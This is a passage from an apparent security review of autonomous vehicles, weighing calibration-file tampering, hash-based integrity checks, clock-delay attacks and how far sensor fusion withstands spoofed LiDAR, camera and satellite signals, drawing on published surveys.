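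How much the calibration file matters in a remote attack depends on the car's other defences. If an intruder can send steering and braking commands as easily as change the file, sending commands is the greater threat. If the car authenticates those commands but leaves the file unprotected, changing the file is easier and deserves its own review. Blocking the direct attack can also make the file the easiest remaining target, so the assessor has to rate the file again after that fix.

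The argument doesn't apply to attacks that work without access to the vehicle's internal systems. Lao and colleagues disturbed LiDAR localization by hiding roadside objects, and FusionRipper needs only false satellite signals. There is also little direct evidence about what an intruder would choose. Only 6 of the 54 attacks in the survey by Shen, Wang and colleagues involved compromised software or tampering with a model's training, so the comparison between a false calibration and direct control rests mainly on reasoning.

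### Do signatures settle the matter?

Another reason to spend less effort here is that cryptographic checks can protect stored data with little overhead. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on a small-scale self-driving car. The car's computer regularly calculated a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for its object detector and the related configuration files, and compared it with a trusted copy. The check detected every change at every speed they tested. In one run, the system detected tampering within 0.03 seconds and restored the correct files 0.002 seconds later, without a restart.

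The same check would work on a calibration file. The 0.03 seconds is probably a favourable case, because the checks ran only every one, three or five seconds. With five seconds between checks, a car at 30 metres per second could travel 150 metres before the next one. Checking the file each time a program loads it would avoid most of that delay.

Signatures do not close the gaps described earlier. Delayed clock messages still pass authentication, and laboratory experiments have confirmed that the delays shift the clock. A car can also sign a false calibration value that it learned online from its surroundings, but no one has demonstrated that attack. The possibility is a good reason to test online calibration before release, but a weaker reason to assume that attackers can already control it.

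### How much does fusion protect?

The remaining argument for putting less effort into reviewing these parts is that fusion masks an error in a single sensor. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested with fusion only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localization, so their count doesn't show whether fusion would have stopped the other 55. The same uncertainty applies to object detectors, so it doesn't justify putting less effort into localization than into detection.

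The review by Khan, Islam and Hasan points to the same shortage of tests. Only 7 of its 48 studies attacked fusion, while 16 proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question. FusionRipper, one of the seven, showed that Apollo's fusion resisted random false positions but usually failed against well-timed ones.

Khan, Islam and Hasan also simulated an attack that places a false pedestrian at the same point in the camera image and the LiDAR data. They report that the two false signals together can produce a confident detection. They inserted both signals into recorded data, so the result supports their claim about fusion software but doesn't show that an attacker could produce matching signals on a road.

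Fusion offers even less protection when the sensors share false state, such as a wrong entry for the whole sensor kit. This failure follows from the geometry, however many attacks researchers have tried. The surveys contain little about how easily an attacker could cause it.
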